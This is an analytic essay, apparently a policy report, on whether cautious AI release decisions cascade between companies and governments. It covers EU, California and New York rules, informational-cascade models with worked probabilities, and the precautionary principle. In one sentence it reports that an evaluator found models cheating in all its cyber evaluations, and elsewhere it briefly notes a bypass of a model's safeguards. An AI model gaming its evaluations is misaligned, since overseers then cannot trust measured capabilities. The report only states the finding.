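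The code is more flexible about safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "appropriate", and its examples include restricting access to vetted users. A company can meet the requirement with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If nearly all providers came to accept vetted access as the best protection for models that are good at cyberattack, a company without it would need to be ready to justify its choice, because it must show European officials on request why it chose the practices it relies on. It could still argue that its own approach was at least as safe, and the code encourages methods that reduce a danger without blocking useful work.

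Measure 4.1 lets each company set its own capability threshold. Signatories define risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. Two companies could have identical test results, choose different tiers and margins, and reach opposite decisions. The European AI Office might find one company's explanation inadequate, but the code sets no common numerical threshold for it to apply.

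Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) already compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI against this measure. It also has columns for three Chinese developers but lists no frameworks for them. A company may therefore face public criticism for falling short of the code even if the code does not legally bind it.

### When a rival's model counts

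The code also requires companies to consider information about "similar models", which can include a rival's. A serious incident or near miss involving such a model can oblige a company to reassess its own framework or update its report to the AI Office. A rival's decision to restrict a model after inconclusive tests probably doesn't count as either, but it may still be relevant information that the company must consider when it lists its own model's risks. The company then has a duty to look into the danger, which is much weaker than a duty to adopt the same restriction.

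A separate provision about "similarly safe or safer models" usually does not let a company rely on a rival's safety finding. A company may compare its new model with a safe reference model if it foresees no materially different danger, the new model scores no higher on relevant tests apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company knows of no other reason to think the new model riskier. The reference model must have gone through the full risk process or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know enough about the reference model, including its weights, to assess it fully, and it hardly ever knows this much about any model but its own.

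A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described this provision as "pretty broad ranging". If a model qualifies, the company does not have to hire an external evaluator for it, give outside researchers free access to it, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. A cautious finding could therefore spread quickly among one company's models, all of which might depend on the same reference model, without spreading to its rivals.

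A competitor's behaviour can also loosen the rules. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But when one developer releases a powerful open model, the code may no longer require others to protect their weaker models from theft. OpenAI and Google use similar reasoning in the clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival has few.

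### What California and New York require

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's main law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. The state does not set the thresholds, so a large developer could choose a higher one than its rivals, provided it published its approach.

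The law can still make voluntary practices matter more. The California Legislature requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This requirement could turn one company's safeguard into a standard by which others are judged. If enough developers adopt the safeguard, or a standards body writes it down, a company that lacks it has to describe its approach in a way that makes the omission visible. But the company only has to describe its approach, not adopt the safeguard, and a single company's cautious finding is not an industry consensus.

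The law requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it, so a voluntary commitment can become a legal duty for the company that made it. This could make companies more reliable, but it could also encourage them to write vague frameworks that are hard to violate, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The evidence that the states copied each other is much stronger than the evidence that the companies did. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that New York's governor approved the original bill on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's. Both laws contain the same sentence about developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That sentence describes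 the legislators' purpose and creates no duty, though a lawyer in a negligence case might quote it alongside evidence of what other developers do.

The amendments also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each one after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The extra duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

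### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

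Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, auditors will have little to judge a company by except its own framework and its competitors' practices. The first auditors could therefore strongly influence what counts as normal. If one of them works for several companies, it may recommend to all of them a safeguard it first saw at one. That could spread a good safeguard quickly, but also one that made sense only for the first company's model.

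### Do auditors prefer caution?

Auditors have a reason to lean towards caution. If an auditor clears a model that later helps someone carry out an attack, people will ask what it missed. If it raises a false alarm, users lose some useful features, but few people will know the alarm was false. Auditors may also gain from alarming results, since a public institute can use them to justify its budget and a private auditor can use them to sell more tests.

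But auditors also depend on developers. AISI and CAISI do much of their testing under voluntary agreements, and a company that dislikes their conclusions could give them less access next time. The auditors hired under the White House commitments will want to keep their clients. To limit this pressure, Europe's code requires external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also sets a normal limit of 30 business days on how long a company can delay the publication of findings by outside researchers who test models already on the market.

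The public record shows little sign of systematic exaggeration. AISI reported that Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, listed the ways its test was easier than a real attack, and disclosed its own mistake with the router. It also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could inflate some scores. An evaluator trying to frighten people would have had good reason to omit these details. CAISI's praise for Anthropic's safeguards helped the case for lifting the government's June directive. Irregular reported that Astra could not solve its hardest challenges.

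AISI's forecasts are perhaps the best evidence on whether evaluators are habitually alarmist. Models' cyber ability advanced faster in 2026 than the institute had predicted, even though the institute kept raising its predictions through the year. An alarmist evaluator would be expected to overestimate progress more often than underestimate it. But in the biology trial, experts and forecasters expected models to help novices far more than the models did. Evaluators may therefore err in different directions in different fields, partly because they can quickly learn whether a cyberattack works but rarely see anyone try to make a virus.

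Evaluators mostly publish results about models that are already newsworthy, and nobody has published a full record of when they advised developers to restrict a model and when they said there was no need. Without that record, nobody can calculate how often their caution turned out to be unnecessary. Auditors' incentives also depend on the task. An auditor checking one finding can gain a reputation for accuracy by contradicting it. An auditor that repeats a test on every new model has less to gain by dropping the test, even after the danger has come to look smaller, because the auditor would be blamed if the danger turned out to be real.

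## Does the spread fit the theory of informational cascades?

In an informational cascade, people infer the truth from one another's decisions and stop acting on their own evidence. The theory explains how one company's cautious finding could lead all its rivals to restrict their models, including rivals whose own tests found nothing wrong. Developers' behavior in 2025 and 2026 fits the theory poorly, because they acted on their own test results and sometimes released a model soon after a competitor had restricted a similar one. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 fits the theory better.

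### The basic model

Economists published two versions of the theory in 1992. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, equally reliable for everyone, and can see where earlier people went but not why. Suppose 99 of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, which cancels the first person's hint, so she goes by the 51% odds and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

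Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, used a simpler yes-or-no choice that people make in a fixed order. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p* and sees all the earlier decisions. Nobody gains anything by conforming. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the first person follows her signal. The second person does the same if his signal agrees with her decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. When the first two decisions match, the third person should copy them even if her own signal disagrees, because the first decision reflected a signal and the second probably did. Her decision then reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person and everyone after him copy too.

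The chance that such a run settles on the right answer is *p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²). If signals are right 80% of the time, that is 86%. If they are right 60% of the time, it is 63%, so people who can watch everyone else do hardly better than people who see only their own signal. If people could also see one another's signals, a long enough line of them would almost certainly get the answer right. Everyone in the model is rational, but anyone who copies doesn't reveal their own signal to the people who come later. An availability cascade is different, because repetition and the fear of seeming careless can drive it even if nobody learns anything from anyone else's decision.

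### A worked example with cautious companies

In the 1992 models, both kinds of mistake can be equally bad, but a developer deciding whether to restrict an AI model usually considers one worse than the other. Let *c* be the loss from restricting a safe model and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one without protection. If the probability of danger is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from restricting and *qL* from releasing. Restricting therefore has the lower expected loss when *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*).

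This example uses invented numbers. Several companies have models so similar that either all of them are dangerous or none is. Before any tests, the probability of danger is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each company runs one private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a clear result divides them by 4. *L* is nine times *c*, so a company restricts when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

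| Earlier decisions | Company's own test gives an alarm | Company's own test is clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% chance of danger: restrict | 5.9%: release |
| One restriction | 80%: restrict | 20%: restrict |
| One release | 20%: restrict | 1.5%: release |
| Two releases | 5.9%: release | 0.4%: release |

The first company follows its own test. If it restricts, the second company restricts even if its own test is clear, because the first company's alarm and the second's clear result cancel out and leave the original 20%, which is above the threshold. Every later company is in the same position, so the first company's restriction is enough to make all the others restrict.

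A run of releases starts only after two companies in a row release. If the first company releases and the second restricts, the third can tell that the first had a clear result and the second an alarm. The two results cancel out, so the third company starts afresh at 20%, and the restriction does not start a run.

Suppose the models are in fact safe, and let *x* be the probability that a run of restrictions eventually starts. There is a 0.2 chance that the first company gets a false alarm and starts one immediately. There is a 0.8 × 0.2 chance that the first company releases and the second gets a false alarm, which returns everyone to the starting position. So:

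*x* = 0.2 + 0.16*x*, which gives *x* = 0.2/0.84, or about 24%.

If the models are dangerous, the chance of an alarm is 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the same reasoning gives 0.8/0.84, or about 95%. These figures are for a long line of companies, but they are almost the same for the fifth of five.

Now suppose five companies publish their test results and decide together. Alarms and clear results still cancel one for one. Two alarms and three clear results leave a 5.9% chance of danger, so everyone releases. Three alarms and two clear results leave 50%, so everyone restricts. A false alarm now requires at least three wrong tests out of five, which has a probability of:

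10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 6%.

By the same calculation, the companies restrict dangerous models about 94% of the time. The last column below gives each company's expected cost, which is 0.8 × *c* × the chance of restricting a safe model, plus 0.2 × 9*c* × the chance of releasing a dangerous one.

| How companies decide | Restrict if safe | Restrict if dangerous | Expected cost |
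|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses only its own test | 20% | 80% | 0.52*c* |
| Each also sees earlier decisions (fifth company) | 24% | 95% | 0.28*c* |
| Five companies pool their results | 6% | 94% | 0.15*c* |

Copying is a sensible policy in this example. It nearly halves the expected loss compared with ignoring everyone else, because it catches many more dangerous models with only slightly more false alarms. Pooling nearly halves the loss again, entirely by avoiding false alarms.

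Restrictions spread so easily here because 20% is above the threshold, so a company with no test would restrict. Rules that require a developer to show that a model is safe have the same effect. If *L* were only three times *c*, the threshold would be 25% and the pattern would reverse. One release would start a run of releases, while a run of restrictions would need two restrictions in a row. Safe models would end up restricted about 5% of the time, but dangerous ones only about 76% of the time.

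The example also shows that a series of restrictions can prove little. If five companies restrict one after another, an outsider should put the chance of danger at 50%, the same as after the first company, because the other four would have restricted whatever their tests found. If five independent tests had all indicated danger, the chance would be 99.6%.

A run based on so little evidence is easy to break. If a public evaluator did an equally good test and got a clear result, the probability of danger would fall from 50% to 20%, and the next company with a clear result of its own would release. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal can end a cascade even if it is somewhat less reliable than each person's private signal. Here, a public test that was right 70% of the time would be enough.

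### If any one alarm binds everyone

False alarms can also multiply when no one draws inferences from anyone else's findings. Suppose a regulator makes all companies impose restrictions whenever any one of five independent tests gives an alarm, and each test wrongly flags a safe model only 5% of the time. The chance that all five tests clear a safe model is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so there is a 23% chance of a false alarm that binds every company.

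This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes for groups in which any member can act alone. Even if all the members are well-meaning and unbiased, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For four people with a 16% probability each, that chance is about 50%.

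Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in reverse when any member can block an action, as with the veto in the UN Security Council, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

Developers face both versions. A binding alarm would give control to the most worried tester, but one company can also undo everyone else's caution by releasing a dangerous model that anyone can download. If five companies each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging such a model safe, there would be a 23% chance that at least one released it.

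Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their data and reasoning, allow for possibly being the outlier, or defer to the group, for example by majority vote. They cite the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 until they could agree on guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The table below applies different voting rules to the five tests, assuming that each test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time.

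| Alarms needed to restrict | False alarm on a safe model | Dangerous model caught |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 99.97% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 94% |

With the 20% starting probability and 10% threshold from the earlier example, the best rule is to act once there are two alarms. Waiting for a simple majority would allow too many dangerous models to be released, since missing one is nine times as bad as a false alarm. But acting on a single alarm greatly reduces accuracy and adds very little protection.

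A common objection is that people who defy the group are often right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that even Bostrom and colleagues doubt that their principle would have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have made lone action too rare. The one tester to raise an alarm may likewise have found a danger that everyone else missed. The others therefore have good reason to look at that tester's evidence before they decide, but this doesn't justify a rule that binds them automatically.

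No law in Europe, California or New York requires other companies to act on one company's alarm. The same arithmetic applies within a company, though, if it runs many tests and restricts a model whenever one result is worrying. Anthropic did not follow such a rule in 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4 under standard protections despite some inconclusive scores.

### Do people copy in experiments?

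Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known laboratory test in 1997. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held one "a" and two "b"s. They chose an urn at random without telling participants which it was. Each participant privately drew a ball from it and then guessed aloud which urn it was. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 runs, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

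Other researchers questioned whether people reason as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than rational updating did. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others. Substantial cascades formed in both. That reward is a rough stand-in for a company's fear of being the only one without a safeguard.

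Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* and concluded that people copy others too little. When the evidence favoured following others against their own signal, participants made the better choice only 44% of the time. On average, they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. An earlier version of the paper reports that they earned 53% of the possible payoff in these situations, about what they would have earned by guessing.

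Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, disputed the size of this effect. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, mostly from the same experiments. They found that participants made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others and 92% when they should have followed their own signal, earning 87% and 93% of what was possible. People switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1, so they still relied too much on their own signals, but the mistake cost them much less than Weizsäcker had thought.

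In the example with cautious companies, a company that sees one restriction and then gets a clear result faces an expected cost of 1.8*c* if it releases and 0.8*c* if it restricts. The ratio is 2.25 to 1, so companies that behaved like the average participant would copy on either estimate, though only just on Weizsäcker's. Students guessing about urns are a weak guide to companies with large safety teams and billions of dollars at stake, but similar behaviour also appears where the stakes are high. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

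A company that trusts its own test too much can help later companies, because its decision reveals the test result and gives them more to learn from.

### Where AI developers differ from the model

AI companies have more choices than restricting or releasing. A decision reveals more about the evidence behind it when there are many finely graded options, but adding a single middle option can make it reveal less. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine people guessing in turn whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, each with a signal that is right 70% of the time and a penalty equal to the square of their error. If they can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows her signal, and her expected penalty is 0.3. If she can also answer ½, her expected penalty for doing so is only 0.25, so she answers ½ whatever her signal is. Her answer then reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone after her answers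 ½ too.

Releasing a model with extra safeguards is one such middle option. Anthropic had decided on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before the model was ready to test, so its rivals could learn almost nothing about the test results from that decision. They could learn much more from the system card.

A restriction is also hard to interpret if companies accept different levels of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* lists as unsolved how to make developers' criteria for acceptable risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare. Suppose one company in the example thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is then 5%, so it restricts even after a clear test, because the chance of danger is still 5.9%. A rival that assumes the company uses the usual 10% threshold will wrongly conclude that the test raised an alarm.

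The companies also test different models, so an alarm about one is weaker evidence about another. A company with a much less capable model has good reason to ignore the alarm. This makes cascades less likely than in the example, where every model was equally dangerous.

Developers publish some of their test results, which brings them closer to pooling their evidence, but partial disclosure does not always prevent permanent mistakes. The 2021 survey describes a version of the model in which these mistakes can occur even though each person sees the previous person's signal as well as everyone's decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that releasing weak evidence before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative. Their example was sketchy reports about the health benefits of oat bran. A developer that announces a vague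 danger without the evidence could do similar harm.

The order of decisions is not fixed either. If companies can choose when to act, the one with the best information has the least reason to wait. The others may then all follow at once, relying only on that company's evidence. That could produce a burst of restrictions like the one in the summer of 2025, but so could three companies releasing new models at about the same time.

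Unlike people in the basic model, companies and governments can change their minds, as Google did about Deep Think and the US government did about its June directive. The right decision also changes as models improve. In one of the 1992 calculations, the right choice has a 5% chance of changing after the first 100 people have decided. That possibility alone makes the next person follow their own signal, and the chance that the crowd eventually switches is over 9%. New models come out every few months, so a rival's restriction from the spring should carry much less weight by the autumn.

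False alarms may nevertheless be slower to correct than missed dangers. A company that releases a model can see whether people misuse it, but one that keeps the model restricted learns little about what would have happened if it had released it. To find out, it has to run expensive experiments, such as the laboratory trial with novices.

Pooling results is less useful when companies share tests. In the worked example, the five companies' errors were independent. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the tests share a feature that makes all five give the same result, and that this shared result is still right 80% of the time. The chance of a false alarm after pooling would rise from 6% to 13%. If all five companies' tests raised an alarm, the probability of danger would be only 58%, compared with 99.6% if the errors were independent. SecureBio's virology questions could have had this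 effect in 2025.

### How well the theory fits the two episodes

The clearest sign of an informational cascade would be a company that got a reassuring result but restricted its model anyway because a rival had restricted one. There is no documented case of this among the developers. In the biology episode, OpenAI and Google had inconclusive results. In the worked example, an inconclusive test leaves the probability of danger at 20%, so a company with a 10% threshold would restrict its model even if no rival had done so.

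A company willing to accept a 25% risk would release a model if it estimated the risk at 20%, but a rival's restriction could raise that estimate to 50% and change its decision. So whether Anthropic's decision made the difference for OpenAI or Google depends on how much risk each was willing to accept, which neither has stated as a probability. Both acted only when they had a new model to release, which suggests that Anthropic's influence was limited.

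The cyberattack episode is even harder to explain as a cascade among developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public soon after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, although the two models did equally well on the UK institute's simulated company network. In the worked example, no company with a similar model releases it once a run of restrictions has begun. OpenAI evidently had more confidence in its safeguards or judged the consequences differently.

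The US government was much more like a late decision-maker in the model. It had less evidence than Anthropic, and it reacted to Amazon's fairly minor bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards as if Anthropic's decision had already raised its estimate of the danger. It also backed down after further tests, as the theory predicts for a belief based on little evidence, though Anthropic's promises probably mattered more. But officials had also heard Anthropic's warning directly and had some test results of their own, so they were not relying on Anthropic's decision alone.

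## Is this what risk philosophy would call a precautionary cascade?

"Precautionary cascade" does not appear to be an established term in philosophy or the study of risk, but it can be defined by drawing on two older debates. One is about the precautionary principle, a family of principles that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm. The other is about how fears spread between people and institutions. Sunstein (2005) connects the two in *Precautions against What?*, arguing that people take precautions mostly against risks that come easily to mind, and that social cascades help explain why those risks differ between countries.

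The AI companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026 do not amount to a precautionary cascade under a definition based on these debates. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 comes closest, but it involved only one government following one company. Whether a cascade is a mistake is a separate question. In 2019, many regulators rightly grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of each other. In 2021, many European countries paused a Covid-19 vaccine, also within days of each other, and most of those pauses were probably mistakes.

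### What the precautionary principle requires

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

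The usual motive for a precautionary principle is past experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent the damage. People who agree about such cases still disagree about whether the principle is a decision rule, a standard of evidence or a rule about who has to prove what.

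Under the best-known decision rule, maximin, people choose the option with the least bad worst case. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they choose the option that, at worst, falls least short of the best available choice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compared the two rules using the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the lake needs the iron, will recover anyway or will die anyway. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

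| | Lake needs iron | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst case is −17 with the iron and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could be 7 points worse than adding iron, while adding iron could be at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret favours the iron. Each rule has defenders who consider it precautionary, yet the two rules lead to opposite choices here.

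As a standard of evidence, the principle changes which errors people try hardest to avoid. Scientists usually guard against false positives, such as announcing a nonexistent link between a chemical and a disease. A regulator may have more reason to fear missing a real link. Toxicologists therefore build in a safety margin when they set a limit for humans, taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100. Critics object that giving extra weight to signs of danger will distort people's beliefs over time. One answer is that a regulator can treat a substance as dangerous without believing that it is. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence.

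The burden-of-proof version can be extremely demanding. NECSI, a research institute that studies complex systems, holds that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm without near-certainty that it is safe. Most defenders ask only for proof up to some agreed standard. Changing who bears the burden also changes who has a reason to look for evidence. A company might prefer not to test a product it is allowed to sell until someone proves it harmful, but it needs the tests if it has to show safety first. Anthropic's older policy, which allowed release if a model was far enough below the danger thresholds, put the burden on the company.

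Most official versions also require precautions to be proportionate to the size of the threat and the strength of the evidence. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, praises the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which call for examining the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. The economist Alan Randall adds that a good precaution should produce new evidence about the threat. Releasing an AI model to a few vetted users can do this if the developer studies how they use it, whereas withholding the model produces much less evidence.

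### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He considers them truisms, though useful against people who demand certainty before they will act. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His reason is that regulation creates risks too. If a government bans a pesticide, for example, farmers may switch to a worse one. Since regulating, not regulating and everything in between all carry possible risks, the strong version forbids all of them.

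A strict rule against any action that might lead to a serious cyberattack would rule out both releasing an advanced cyber model and withholding it. Releasing it could help criminals break into hospitals, but withholding it could leave hospitals with security flaws that the model would have found, and criminals might find those flaws with a different model.

Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give useful advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, trust nature more than technology, and forget the side effects of regulation. They also tend to ignore probabilities when a danger is frightening. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment on the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. People given a vivid description of the cancer would pay the same amount to remove the risk even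 if it was ten times as high. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment for accepting a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as for accepting a 100% chance. If officials react similarly to biological weapons, they may respond in much the same way whether a company thinks its model is 1% or 10% likely to help someone make one.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this challenge the dilemma objection, because the principle seems to be either trivial or self-defeating. One reply is that a feared harm must be reasonably plausible before the principle applies. Hopster notes that philosophers have several names for this requirement, including the "anti-paranoia requirement". It excludes fantasies, but Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it doesn't solve Sunstein's problem. The side effects of a precaution can be plausible too, and then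 the principle still supports both taking and rejecting the precaution.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, instead limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, the other options could end unacceptably, and the feared outcomes are realistic. Gardiner thinks this captures the core of the principle and fits our intuitions about buying insurance. Steel objects that these cases are easy, because many decision rules recommend avoiding a catastrophe when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. The core therefore gives little guidance once the sacrifice is substantial. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's version fits our intuitions, and argues that the precautions people take in navigation fit them better.

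Gardiner's conditions fit decisions about AI models poorly. Developers and users care a lot about the benefits of a powerful model, so they do not meet the condition about gains. Withholding the model also guarantees very little if a rival will soon release a similar one.

Steel offers a more flexible answer. In his version of the principle, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, but people have to specify how much evidence they require, which harm they want to avoid and which precaution they recommend. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the rule used to justify it does not also count against it, and efficient, meaning that no less burdensome precaution would also be consistent. Steel thinks, for example, that nobody could use the principle to justify the 2003 US invasion of Iraq if no version of it could consistently recommend invading.

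A rule against any action that might lead to serious cyberattacks would fail the consistency test if withholding a model might also lead to such attacks. A narrower rule could pass, such as one requiring a developer to give a model to defenders first whenever its tests show that the model can write attacks that earlier models could not. Anthropic did roughly this in April 2026.

Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, starts from the idea that both precaution and the lack of it have moral downsides, and asks how serious a downside is acceptable. Decision-makers can always delay and collect better information, but delay has downsides too. OpenAI chose to delay with Astra in August 2026 and had its answer within 25 days.

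Defenders of the principle also reply that Sunstein treats the risks of acting and not acting as if they usually balanced. Steel examined past cases and found that governments had often been slow to respond to real dangers, while many supposed examples of excessive caution were minor, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. That history is a good reason to take early warnings seriously, but it may not apply to cyberattacks, where the same model is useful to both attackers and defenders.

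These replies show that a precautionary principle need not be paralysing if its application depends on the costs, evidence and alternatives in each case. A developer or government then cannot justify a restriction just by calling it precautionary. Many official formulations of the principle offer little help in weighing these factors. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, acknowledge complaints that such formulations are too vague to guide decisions.

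### How repetition makes a danger seem larger

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this habit can spread a fear through a whole society. When some people express the fear, others find it more plausible because they have heard it, and they make it more familiar still by repeating it. Some repeat it because they have learned from what others seem to believe, while others go along to avoid disapproval.

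One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. About 1% of it was UDMH, which causes cancer. In January 1989 its manufacturer was halfway through a two-year study on rats and mice. Moderate amounts of Alar had caused no extra tumours, but high doses of UDMH had. From these early results, an environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. It planned its publicity so that people would hear the message repeatedly from many outlets. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones.

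The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, but by the time it announced this figure, demand for apples had collapsed and many schools had stopped serving them. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. The agency later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the environmental group's. Kuran and Sunstein argue that officials who doubted the danger had a strong reason to keep quiet, because nobody wanted to seem careless about children's health. They acknowledge in a footnote that others thought the case against Alar was based on solid science.

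Fear of disapproval can influence officials even when they have learned nothing new. After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, rumours of a bomb spread. Kuran and Sunstein think the officials responsible did not believe the rumours but treated them as serious in public, because a denial would have seemed callous. The government soon adopted new airport security measures that would cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year.

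Kuran and Sunstein do not regard all such cascades as harmful, since a campaign can draw attention to a real problem that people have neglected. They also distinguish cascades, in which some people's alarm causes alarm in others, from cases in which a single event makes millions of people see a danger independently.

Sunstein suspects that the precautionary principle itself spread partly through a cascade. Versions of it appear in at least 14 international documents. Negotiators may have assumed that a principle used so often must be sensible, and a country that refused to include it risked looking indifferent to the environment.

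### A definition, with objections

Combining the two debates gives a definition with four conditions. A series of decisions is a precautionary cascade if:

1. Several actors take precautions one after another, and the later ones know what the earlier ones did.
2. Each justifies its precaution by a serious harm that nobody has proved.
3. The earlier precautions are among the reasons for the later ones, so that at least some of the later actors would not otherwise have acted when they did.
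4. Little new evidence about the harm arrives in between.

This concept is broader than an informational cascade, because followers may act out of fear of blame as well as learn from others, and they need not ignore their own evidence completely. It is narrower in another way, since it excludes a series of companies loosening their safeguards. *The Policy Consequences of Cascade Blindness* (Elga and Oppenheimer, 2018) discusses an unrelated kind of cascade, which concerns systems that pool their resources, such as banks that insure one another.

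For a sequence to count as visible, the later actor has to know about the earlier decision, but the public doesn't. Officials and executives often talk privately before they announce anything, so the later actor may know about a decision before it is public. If several governments decide together, they have made an agreement, and none of them has followed another. When announcements come only hours apart, their order is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

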